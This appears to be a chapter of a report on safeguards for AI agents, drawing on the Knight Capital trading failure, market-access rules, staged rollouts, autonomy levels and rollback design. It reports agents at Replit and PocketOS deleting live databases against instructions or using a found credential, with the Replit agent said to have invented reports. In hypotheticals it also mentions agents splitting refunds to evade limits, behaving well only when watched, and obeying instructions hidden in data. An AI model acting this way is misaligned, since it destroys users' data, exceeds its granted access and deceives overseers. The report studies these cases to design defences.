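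When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in others. It lost more than $460 million and paid another $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

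### The steps a second person could have caught

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the disaster. This was an ideal case for a second person, who would have had one installation to check over several days and would have known in advance that all eight servers should match. The reviewer could have inspected the servers directly instead of relying on the first technician's account. A program could also have compared the servers.

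Knight's staff also had a chance to notice the fault that morning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Nobody could have approved each order that Knight's router sent. Knight made almost 1,500 trades a second, and reviewing them at two minutes each would have taken about 133,000 hours. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so most would have looked normal. Approving the 212 customer orders would not have helped, because those orders were genuine and the fault was in how the router carried them out.

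Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not show the applicable limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to fix the router while it was trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. A second technician might well have approved this change, since the newest code was the obvious thing to suspect.

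### One limit at work

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. One of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much money, but the router had no such shutdown.

The unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million for each second of the 45 minutes. Knight lost about 6.9% of that total. If the positions grew steadily and the loss stayed proportional, an automatic limit would have had these effects:

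| Limit on unwanted positions | Time until trading stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $50 million | 20 seconds | $3.5 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The smaller losses are probably overestimates because Knight's own trading moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%.

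Even a loose limit would have prevented more than nine-tenths of the loss without identifying its cause. A $2 million limit would probably be too tight, because a broker of Knight's size would exceed it in ordinary business and keep halting. In 2014, SEC staff left the amount to each firm's "reasonable business judgment," according to a summary on Mondaq.

A limit also has to count orders that the program has sent but the market has not yet filled. Suppose the limit is $50 million and the firm has bought $48 million of shares, with another $5 million on order. A check that counts only completed purchases would allow another order, even though the existing orders would already bring the total to $53 million. Knight's position limits for its trading groups had this flaw.

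### What the rules require

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already applied to Knight in 2012. It requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). Brokers must also reject orders whose price or size is out of bounds, or that look like duplicates. These checks must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control.

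The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets rules for releasing a trading algorithm. Before release, a firm must test the algorithm away from its live systems and get authorisation from a person chosen by senior management. It must also set limits on the number of securities traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions taken and the number of trading venues. Britain keeps these testing and deployment rules in the handbook of its regulator, the FCA, under *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*.

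While the algorithm runs, pre-trade limits block orders with abnormal prices or sizes and cap the number of messages it can send. A throttle disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, and only a designated employee can switch it back on. The trader and an independent risk team both monitor the trading, and alerts appear within five seconds.

The firm must also have a kill function to immediately cancel any or all orders that the market has not yet executed. It does not reverse completed trades, so its value depends on how quickly someone uses it. If Knight had received an alert after five seconds and taken another minute to stop the router, it would have built up about $160 million in positions and lost roughly $11 million. A throttle could have acted sooner because it does not need a person to trigger it.

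Both sets of rules still require human approval, but for far fewer things. In the EU, a designated person must review each material change to the live trading systems, and larger changes need a more thorough review. Dual control remains for exceptions. If a firm wants to submit an order that its limits have blocked, the risk team must verify the trade and a designated individual must authorise it.

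The annual reviews are probably the weakest part. EU firms must assess their own systems each year, have internal auditors check the report if they have them, and get senior management's approval. American chief executives must certify that their controls comply with the market access rule. Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed similar ones. The chief executive did not notice that its wording mistakenly certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and all nine believed that the firm complied. In its reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

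### What supervisors have found since

Some brokers still set these limits badly. *Market Access Rule*, published by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, reports that some firms recently set unreasonable thresholds, relied on outside companies' tools without understanding them, or left certain types of order out of their price checks. Knight had the same kind of gap in its price checks. Its limit on how far an order's price could stray from the market's did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, including the 212 that caused the loss. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* adds that some firms kept no record of why their thresholds were reasonable.

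ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls in 2024, after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA's non-binding briefing, published in February 2026, gives no count of the bad orders the controls have stopped.

Part of the briefing addresses the fault at Knight, which made nearly 19,000 trades per customer order. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders, the smaller orders a program sends to fill a customer's order, as well as the size of each one. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the program buys 100 at a time, the check rejects an eleventh purchase because it would bring the total to 1,100.

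ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A trader must not be able to override a hard block, or get around it by splitting an order into smaller ones. A soft block warns the trader before an order reaches the hard limit, and the trader may dismiss the warning. ESMA recommends making the trader do something active first, such as retyping the order's details. The same step might also slow down people who approve agents' actions by habit, although ESMA cites no test of it.

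Some firms require a trader to authorise orders that a program has prepared. ESMA still counts this as algorithmic trading because the program chose the details of the order, so the trader's approval does not exempt the firm from the limits.

Firms now use neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms often turn into orders without human involvement. ESMA wants firms to account for the full range of possible signals when they set limits. A limit on an order's value works the same way whether a formula or a neural network suggested the trade. Testing is harder, because small adjustments to an AI model can add up to a significant change that nobody has tested. ESMA therefore suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model. It also expects them to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which may be difficult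 with a large neural network.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a new section on generative AI, separate from its section on market access. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that AI agents may need new forms of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says that, for generative AI in general, FINRA describes logging prompts and outputs and having people check regularly for errors. Logs and periodic checks mostly find harm after it has happened, whereas a pre-trade limit can stop an order before it executes.

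### Which agent actions resemble orders?

Limits work well on orders because the harm from a bad trade is mostly financial, and an order's price and size give a fair idea of how much could be lost. Many of an AI agent's actions have no comparable measure of potential harm.

| Agent action | What a limit can cap | What can still go wrong within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier or refunding a customer | The amount, and the total per day | A modest payment to a thief |
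| Renting cloud servers | Spending per hour | A server that anyone can access |
| Deleting records | The number of records | The loss of one irreplaceable record |
| Sending email | Messages and recipients per hour | One message containing the payroll |
| Changing a file or setting | The number of changes | One change that exposes a database |

Of the actions AI agents take, payments, refunds and purchases are the most like trading orders. Deletions are less so, because the number of records deleted is only a rough guide to their value. A limit on the number of emails or file changes could stop an agent stuck in a loop, as Knight's router was, but it would not catch a single harmful message or edit. Kiro's reported deletion of a live environment at Amazon might have counted as one action, in which case a limit on the number of actions would not have stopped it.

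Financial markets have not solved this problem either, because an order intended to manipulate prices can be small and normally priced and so pass every limit. The EU therefore also requires firms to run surveillance software that looks for suspicious patterns and alerts staff by the next trading day. The equivalent for an agent's emails would be reviewing them after they were sent, which might reveal a leak but could not prevent it.

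Unlike Knight's router, an agent may also look for ways around a limit. If it cannot make one $5,000 refund, it might try ten of $500. ESMA's objection to splitting orders applies here, and so does the American requirement that the broker control the checks. A company should enforce the limit in the payment system, on the running total of refunds, where the agent cannot change or bypass it.

The throttle may be the most useful idea to borrow. The company's payment system could stop an agent after 20 refunds in ten minutes and wait for a named employee to restart it. That employee would make far fewer decisions than someone approving every refund, and would have evidence each time that something unusual had happened.

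## Do staged rollouts and change windows work for agent actions?

The throttle on refunds stops an agent after 20 payments, whether or not any were wrong. A staged rollout also pauses the agent, but someone checks the first part of the job for mistakes before the agent does the rest.

A company can split one large job, such as updating 10,000 customer records, into stages. It can also expand the agent's authority in stages, by having a person approve each action at first and letting the agent act alone once it has a good record.

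### Splitting one large job

Suppose the agent gets 2% of the 10,000 records wrong. Without stages, it spoils 200 of them before anyone looks. If the company has it update 100 records first and checks them all, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the error rate and n is the number of records in the stage. With p at 2% and n at 100, the chance is 87%. The company will probably stop the agent after about two wrong records. If the agent gets only 0.1% of records wrong, the chance falls to 9.5%. For a 95% chance of seeing an error that rare, the first stage would need about 3,000 records, nearly a third of the job.

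Several stages of increasing size do better than one. The table uses stages of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%. It assumes that errors occur at random, that checkers find every error in a stage before the next one starts, and that the company fixes the cause of an error as soon as checkers find it.

| Records the agent gets wrong | Wrong records without stages | With one stage of 100, then the rest | With stages at 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% |
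|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 28 | 4.4 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.1 | 2.4 |

The four stages also reduce rare errors, but each error prevented costs the company far more. At two minutes a record and $60 an hour, checking costs about $440 on average when the error rate is 2%, or roughly $2 for each wrong record it prevents. At 0.1%, checkers usually have to read far more records before they find an error, so checking costs about $4,800 and prevents fewer than eight errors, at over $600 each. That may be reasonable for medical records but is far too much for a mailing list.

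The 87% is also based on checkers noticing every wrong record. If they notice half, the first stage has a 63% chance of revealing the problem. If they notice only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the chance is 24%.

### What stops the next stage

In an ordinary software release, a program can often decide whether to continue. Slack, for example, treats a statistically unusual error rate in the new version as reason enough to stop, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

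A wrong customer record rarely produces an error message. The database accepts an address that is correctly formatted but belongs to someone else, and the company finds out when a parcel goes to the wrong person. Someone therefore has to compare the first 100 records with the original documents, or write a program that does so without relying on the agent's work.

People can easily misread a clean first stage, as the software company GitLab learned in spring 2026. Three of its staff used AI agents to help replace the system that limits how many requests each user can send. The agents wrote code and tests, and people decided when to widen the rollout. They moved the first five limits from 1% to 50% of traffic on 4 May and to 100% the next day (GitLab, 2026). The old and new systems agreed throughout, but one of the engineers suspected that this was because few users had reached a limit, so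 he set out to generate enough traffic to exceed one.

The next group covered 95 places in the code. For days, the new system ran in shadow mode, calculating what it would do while the old system's decisions still applied. Comparing the two revealed a disagreement over one limit. But GitLab's monitoring did not distinguish a serious fault from an ordinary mismatch, so the warning stayed on a dashboard while the rollout reached 100%. When the new system took over, a small share of users briefly got errors. GitLab immediately turned the new system off with a feature flag, a setting that switches part of a program on or off without a new release.

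GitLab sells the agents it used, and it was rolling out code that agents had written, not actions that agents took on a live system. The fault is still instructive because the stages produced the right evidence and nobody acted on it. An audit also found that the plan had left out 17 of the 121 limits, partly because an agent had overlooked them. A staged rollout cannot reveal work that the agent never does, so the company with 10,000 records also has to count how many the agent changed.

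Google's engineers expect the waiting periods between rollout stages to become a bottleneck as AI increases the volume of code changes, according to Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues in *AI in SRE*. The paper proposes investing in automated health checks that run at machine speed, but reports no results from them.

### When the first stage does not predict the rest

The 87% figure holds only if the first 100 records resemble the others. Suppose the 200 records that the agent gets wrong all came from a business the company bought last year and sit at the end of the database. If the agent starts at the beginning, it makes no errors in the first 100 records, or even in the first 9,000. Choosing the 100 records at random brings the chance of including at least one error back to 87%.

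Companies often choose stages for a different purpose, to contain damage. Amazon Web Services avoids changing more than one availability zone in a region at a time. Each zone is one or more data centres that should be able to fail without affecting the other zones. An agent could similarly finish one branch's customers before starting on another's. That would limit how far a fault spreads, but one branch's records are a poor sample of the rest. A company can therefore check a random sample first and then proceed branch by branch.

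Random sampling does not help when the cause of a failure appears partway through the rollout. If an attacker has hidden instructions in one of the 10,000 records, a first stage of 100 has a 1% chance of including that record, and the agent may handle every later record differently once it has read the instructions. An agent with an unintended aim might also work properly while it can tell that people are checking. So the checks have to continue after the first stage, on records the agent cannot identify in advance.

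Some actions, such as the clerk's $50,000 payment, cannot be done in stages. Sending $1 first would show that the account exists but not that the supplier does. A better substitute is a dry run, which reports what an action would change without changing anything. Google requires every system that its operations agents use to offer one. Dry runs suit deletions and settings changes, whose effects a program can often list in advance, but they would not reveal that a payment was going to a thief.

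### Widening an agent's authority

Papapanagiotou and colleagues also describe how Google grants authority in stages to AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts about faults in Google's services. They define five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, people do everything. At level 2, the agent investigates and prepares a fix, and a person must approve it. At level 3, the agent can act alone in specific, well-defined situations. AI Operator currently works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents.

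To move up, an agent must sustain a statistically significant success rate on past incidents for which experts have verified the correct response. Google scores the agent's final choice strictly, so if the correct response was to return a particular program to a particular version, a vague recommendation to roll back does not count.

An agent can also lose authority within a single request. Separate software checks each proposed fix before carrying it out, and sends a level 3 request to a person for approval if the risk looks high. Google's staff have a "red button" that can pause all the agents' current actions, block new ones or withdraw level 3 authority everywhere.

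Microsoft sells a comparable agent to customers of Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft's *Run modes* advises customers to begin in review mode, where a person approves each action, and to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks. They can then let it act alone on the patterns they consistently approve. But the guide lists autonomous mode as the default for each new incident plan and scheduled task, so customers have to select review mode themselves. Even in review mode, the agent needs approval only for operations on Azure itself and can send emails without it.

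A few weeks of approvals is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that handles five incidents a day will have handled 70 after two weeks and 140 after four. Even if every response was correct, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 4% after 70 incidents, or 2% after 140. (The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of correct responses.) Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct responses in a row, or 20 months.

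The record counts what people approved, so it may include incorrect responses. If reviewers approve almost everything, a careless agent would get the same promotion as a careful one. Google's method is stronger because it compares the agent's answer with a verified one. But Google collects some of its verified answers by asking engineers to accept, change or reject a suggested description of what fixed an incident, and a tired engineer may accept a wrong one.

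The agent may also act differently after its trial. Microsoft says its agent might respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. A company that has approved 50 restarts may never have seen the agent add capacity. Google reduces this difference by limiting level 3 to defined situations.

Task length matters too. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is right 95% of the time at each step. If the steps are independent, it completes a 20-step task correctly only 36% of the time. A company that promoted the agent based on its per-step accuracy would overestimate its reliability on long tasks.

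Some researchers have proposed stricter rules for promotion. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) would grant authority separately for each skill. Promotion would need both evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but demotion would be automatic as soon as quality fell. *Soei* (2026) adds that an agent should lose authority when tests or live results worsen, as they might after an upgrade to a new model, because the new model did not produce the old one's record. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that an agent's autonomy should not exceed the accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept, however capable the agent is. For example, a change to a code repository is reversible but a command to an industrial chemical process is not, so a spotless record with the first is a poor reason to allow the second.

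Amazon's approach avoids having to judge a record. Its DevOps Agent has been able to change customers' systems since August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, but only if the customer turns this on. The customer also gives the agent a role that sets the upper limit on what it can do. AWS's guide, quoted in Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, says this role is "not a standing grant". An operator must approve each action when it runs, and the agent's access then covers only that operation. The customer still has the delays and inattentive approvals that staged authority is supposed to reduce.

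### What operators have measured

Google has measured benefits from AI in its operations, but it has not measured the effect of staged authority. In a controlled comparison, AI-written suggestions about the cause of an incident cut the average time to contain it by 10%. Dashboards that automatically gather relevant evidence cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. In both cases the AI advised a person, who decided what to do. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not give its success rate or compare the harm it caused at different levels of authority.

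The other operators don't seem to have published such a comparison either. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends widening autonomy only as an agent demonstrates reliability, but it bases this advice on reasoning rather than such a comparison. The reasoning is good for repeated mistakes in similar tasks, because a trial period reveals those. It is much weaker for rare mistakes, and for an agent that an attacker takes over after it has gained more autonomy.

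The case for splitting a single large job into stages is stronger, because the arithmetic applies to any worker, human or AI, whose errors are frequent and scattered. But the arithmetic shows only that there will be errors to find. Published experiments have tested approval prompts, not stages of a larger job, so they don't show whether reviewers would find those errors in an agent's work.

### Why organisations restrict when changes happen

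Change windows are mainly meant to ensure that staff are present to notice and fix faults, limit how many customers are affected, and keep changes from interfering with each other. These aims can conflict. A sample configuration for AWS's release software allows releases only from 9 to 5, Monday to Friday, when engineers are at work. Devtron's guide to its release software, *Deployment Window*, recommends maintenance windows outside business hours, when fewer people use the system.

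Both reasons still apply when an agent makes the change. An agent can work at 3 a.m. without overtime, so changes made in quiet hours cost less. But the engineer who would notice its mistake is asleep, so a fault that a colleague might have caught in ten minutes can last until morning. Holidays pose the same problem. IT Brew's *How to pull off a successful holiday change freeze* points out that IT departments often run with fewer people then, and advises companies to settle beforehand who will be on call. Companies still need someone on call when an agent is making the changes.

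Avoiding clashes matters more with agents because they make more changes, but change windows are a crude way to do it, since two agents working in the same window can still interfere with each other. Before each action, Google's software checks whether another is under way and considers the time of day, recent releases and current incidents. Redirecting traffic away from a group of servers may be safe on a quiet night and dangerous at a regional peak, so a rule based only on the hour would be either too strict or too loose.

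If a company allows an agent's changes to go live only during office hours, it should expect a backlog. An agent that prepares 20 changes an hour from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday will have 1,280 waiting, which would take a reviewer about 43 hours to read at two minutes each. Companies have a smaller backlog after a holiday freeze. One engineering manager told IT Brew that companies can spread the waiting releases over January instead of making them all in the same week.

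### The Replit freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

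SFist (2025) also reports that the agent had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and that Lemkin accused it of inventing reports and user data afterwards. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of the cause. Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. According to the software writer Vanlightly, the agent also told Lemkin that the data was gone for good, but he tried a rollback and recovered it.

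The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, much like the written rule that failed to stop the models in Jing's tests. The database accepted the agent's command because the agent still had a working login.

If Lemkin could have revoked the agent's login to the live database when the freeze began, any attempt to delete the data would have failed, even if the agent had misunderstood the freeze, forgotten it or followed someone else's instructions. The agent could still have read code and prepared changes in a separate copy.

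Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit responded by giving applications separate development and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published application uses the live one. The separation is always in place, so it protects users who never declare a freeze. It depends on keeping the live login away from the agent, which could connect to the live database if it found the login in a settings file.

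A freeze on the release pipeline alone would probably not have stopped this deletion, for the same reason that Amazon's reviews missed changes made outside the formal process. Exemptions can create another gap. Devtron lets exempted users make changes during blocked periods, and an agent using such a user's login would presumably be exempt too, just as Kiro had its operator's permissions at Amazon.

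Companies need some exemptions from a change freeze. IT Brew's sources mention serious security flaws, which a company may have promised its customers to fix by a deadline, even during a freeze. A person could issue the agent a login that covers only the system with the flaw and expires within an hour. The agent would have to ask for the login, and the person would know the request was unusual because every other change was waiting.

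## When can an agent's actions be rolled back?

Lemkin recovered his data through a rollback after his freeze failed to protect it. A company that can reliably undo its agents' mistakes doesn't need to catch as many of them in advance. But a rollback restores only the system itself, and much of the harm an agent can do is outside it, such as sending money to a stranger's account or a message to a customer.

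### Restorable, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is restorable if someone can put everything back exactly as it was, for example by returning an edited file to a saved version. It is compensable if a further action can make up for it at a known cost, as when a supplier refunds a mistaken payment. It is irreversible if neither is possible.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds a class for actions that change nothing and another for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery depends on other people or an open-ended effort. The paper sets three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever restores it can already do so without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change.

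The table applies these ideas to common actions. The costs are typical ones and vary between systems.

| Action | Class | How to undo it | What undoing costs or leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file with saved versions | Restorable | Return to the earlier version | Seconds, if nobody has edited it since |
| Changing customer records | Restorable if the old values exist | Copy the old values back | Staff time to separate wrong changes from later correct ones |
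| Deleting a database | Restorable if a copy survives | Cancel the deletion or load a backup | An outage, and any entries since the last backup |
| Releasing faulty software | Restorable, except for its effects on customers | Reinstall the previous version | Minutes, plus whatever went wrong for customers |
| Renting a cloud server | Compensable | Shut it down | The rent so far |
| Buying goods | Compensable | Return them | Postage and staff time |
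| Paying the wrong supplier | Compensable if the recipient cooperates | Ask for the money back | Anything from a phone call to a lawsuit |
| Giving someone access to a system | Partly restorable | Withdraw the access | Seconds, but the person keeps anything already copied |
| Exposing a password | Irreversible | Replace the password | A thief keeps anything already taken |
| Sending a message | Irreversible | Send a correction | The recipient still knows what it said |
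| Deleting a file with no copy | Irreversible | Recreate it | All the work that went into it |

The cost of recovering a wrong payment can vary widely even within one mistake, as Citibank found with Revlon's lenders.

Even when an action can be undone, undoing it can erase work that people have done since. In eight tests, Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the second writer's work every time. A more selective method removed only the first edit, but when both edits were on the same line it left the file for a person to sort out. They found the same problem in a database, where deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check for successful restoration would have passed.

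### The two conditions for undoing harm

A rollback plan helps only if someone notices the harm before the undo period ends, and only if the saved copy is stored where the agent cannot change or delete it.

Suppose an agent deletes the invoicing program's database at 5 p.m. on Friday, and the hosting company keeps deleted databases for 48 hours. If an alarm reaches an engineer at 5:05, she cancels the deletion and the company loses only a few minutes. If nobody notices until the staff arrive at 9 a.m. on Monday, they are 16 hours too late to cancel it.

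They then need a backup. If backups run daily at 3 a.m., the last good copy is from Friday morning, so the company loses 14 hours of entries. If loading it takes two hours, the staff can start work at 11. But if the agent's login could also delete backups, the backups may be gone too.

Deletions are fairly easy to notice because programs stop working. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of file misuse. Among those where it was clear whether the user had noticed, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and the rest never did, usually because a password or key had been silently stolen. Among the reports where the outcome was clear, 40% of users could not recover some or all of what they had lost, and only 31% could recover easily. People are more likely to report bad outcomes, so these shares probably overstate how often agents do permanent damage.

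Wrong data can go unnoticed for much longer than missing data. Railway, which hosts other companies' programs and databases, keeps daily backups for six days and weekly ones for a month, according to its *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. If an agent corrupts some customer addresses and nobody notices for ten days, every daily backup contains the wrong addresses. A weekly backup from before the error has the right ones, but restoring it would discard more than a week of orders. Railway also offers an option to build a second database with the data as it was at any chosen minute in roughly the last four weeks. Staff could copy the correct addresses from it without changing the orders. Railway advises customers to practise restoring, and to record how long it took and how old the backup was.

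### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the system when it hit a login problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, on the hosting service Railway. It used a token, a stored credential for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, Railway did not ask for confirmation, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

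Railway stored its backups of the volume in the volume itself, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote before he knew the outcome. By Sunday he had reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and both men say that Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disasters. He does not say which copy Railway used.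 The agent did delete the live database, but the claim that it also destroyed every recent backup was wrong.

Crane easily met the first condition, since he was publicly asking Railway for help within ten minutes. No recent copy he could see met the second. The data survived because Railway had a copy that neither he nor his agent could reach, but for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

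Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's permissions could be limited. Crane says they could not, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also published the agent's "confession", which listed the rules it had broken. Like the Replit agent's explanation, the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The rules, including one against destructive commands the user had not requested, were only text the agent was supposed to follow.

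### Delayed deletion

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but it offered no such period for deletions made through its API, the interface that programs use. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through the same API command. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

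Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) confirms that the company extended the 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS case. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too. The delay was still in force in August, when Railway told a customer in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody, including its own staff, could shorten it.

In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab explains that when someone deletes a volume, the software marks it for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If someone cancels in that time, the software removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data. The deletion can therefore be reversed until the delay ends, much as a timelocked cryptocurrency payment can be cancelled for a while. In Abdelwahab's simplified published code, a deletion ran immediately unless the request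 specified a delay. Delaying every deletion by default would be safer, because an agent may use a route whose designers never thought to include the delay.

A company can apply the same idea to other actions by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or payments until the next morning. But the delay can cause problems. One Railway customer could not install a replacement program because the deleted volume still counted towards the account's storage limit, according to *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*. Another complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the email was the only sign of a pending deletion for volumes not connected to any program.

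The protection does not cover wiping, which empties a volume without deleting it. Railway's documentation still warns that wiping a volume destroys all its backups. In May, a customer who had replaced a volume by mistake asked for help in *Production Data Loss* (2026). The customer was told that the volume would be recoverable for 48 hours if it had been deleted, but that there was "no path forward" if it had been wiped. An agent with enough access could presumably wipe a volume too, so a company still needs a copy of its data somewhere else, under a login that its agents do not have.

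### Software built around undo

Researchers proposed designing agents' software around undo before coding agents were common. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it. Their software therefore lets an agent act first and gives the user a way to reverse the action. Before deleting an email, for example, it could save a local copy. To avoid storing every version, it could also group actions and save the system's state only between groups. Where no undo exists, the user limits the possible damage in advance, for instance by letting the agent read emails but not send them.

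One of their examples of undo is deleting a Slack message after sending it. This does not count as restoration under Waghmare and Sufi's third requirement, because someone may already have read the message.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud services and can undo its own actions. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and attempt a fix. As *POLAR* (2026) describes the design, the software saves the system's state before each attempt and records the actions taken. A severity score determines whether to keep the fix. If the fix is rejected, an undo agent reverses the actions, which should leave the service no worse than before and let the agents try something else. On two sets of test problems, the system fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. This measures successful repairs, not harm avoided, and the evidence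 comes only from those tests, as *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes.

Actions are harder to undo when they affect things outside the system. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent's own memory can always be restored to an earlier point, but the outside world often cannot. Restoring only the memory can cause new harm. For example, if an agent pays a supplier and its software then restores a state saved before the payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems that address this problem. ACRFence keeps a separate log of irreversible actions that survives the rollback. Planarian records a compensating action for each outside change and runs those actions during a rollback, which works only if the compensating action exists and succeeds.

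*Cordon* (Dong, 2026) holds back outside effects until the software has checked the whole task, so the check can catch harmful combinations of steps that an allow list would let through one by one. Dong reports fewer irreversible failures with modest delays. The approach suits tasks that end with an email or a payment better than tasks in which the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined. Most of the systems it surveyed could not trace which actions followed from a bad piece of information, so they could not identify what to undo.

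### Should reversibility decide what needs approval?

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a rule for each class. An agent could make restorable changes and report them afterwards. For compensable actions, it would ask first or stay within an approved budget. It would always ask before an action that is hard to recover from, and never take an irreversible one by itself.

There is a good argument for concentrating approvals this way, because a reliable undo can protect a company better than a routine approval. Suppose that losing a database would cost $500,000, and that undoing the deletion in time would cost $5,000. If the company undoes 90% of wrongful deletions in time, each one costs on average

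0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $54,500.

Without undo, an approver who caught 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would reduce the average cost only to $432,000. An approver would have to catch about 89% to reduce the cost as much as the undo period does. The dollar amounts and the 90% are invented. Exposing a password can't be undone, so the company has to stop the action beforehand.

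Small reversible actions can add up to lasting harm. If an agent cuts a price by 1% every hour, anyone can reverse each cut, but after a day the price is 21% lower and customers have placed orders that the company may have to honour. A limit has to apply to the total change from the starting price, just as brokers have to count the running total of a program's orders. Mistakes can also become harder to undo over time. An agent that makes 20 changes an hour will have made 160 more after eight hours, and some of them may depend on the first mistake.

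Someone also has to classify every action, and the right category often depends on the circumstances. Deleting a Railway volume was reversible through the website but not through the API. Closing a browser tab can destroy an unsaved draft or leave it recoverable, depending on the browser and the editor. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the pair's draft labels with an AI system's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were more cautious. He was checking his own team's work and mostly approving the AI's suggestions, so this doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests the categories leave a lot of room for judgment. The safe default is to treat an unknown action as irreversible, which means more approval prompts.

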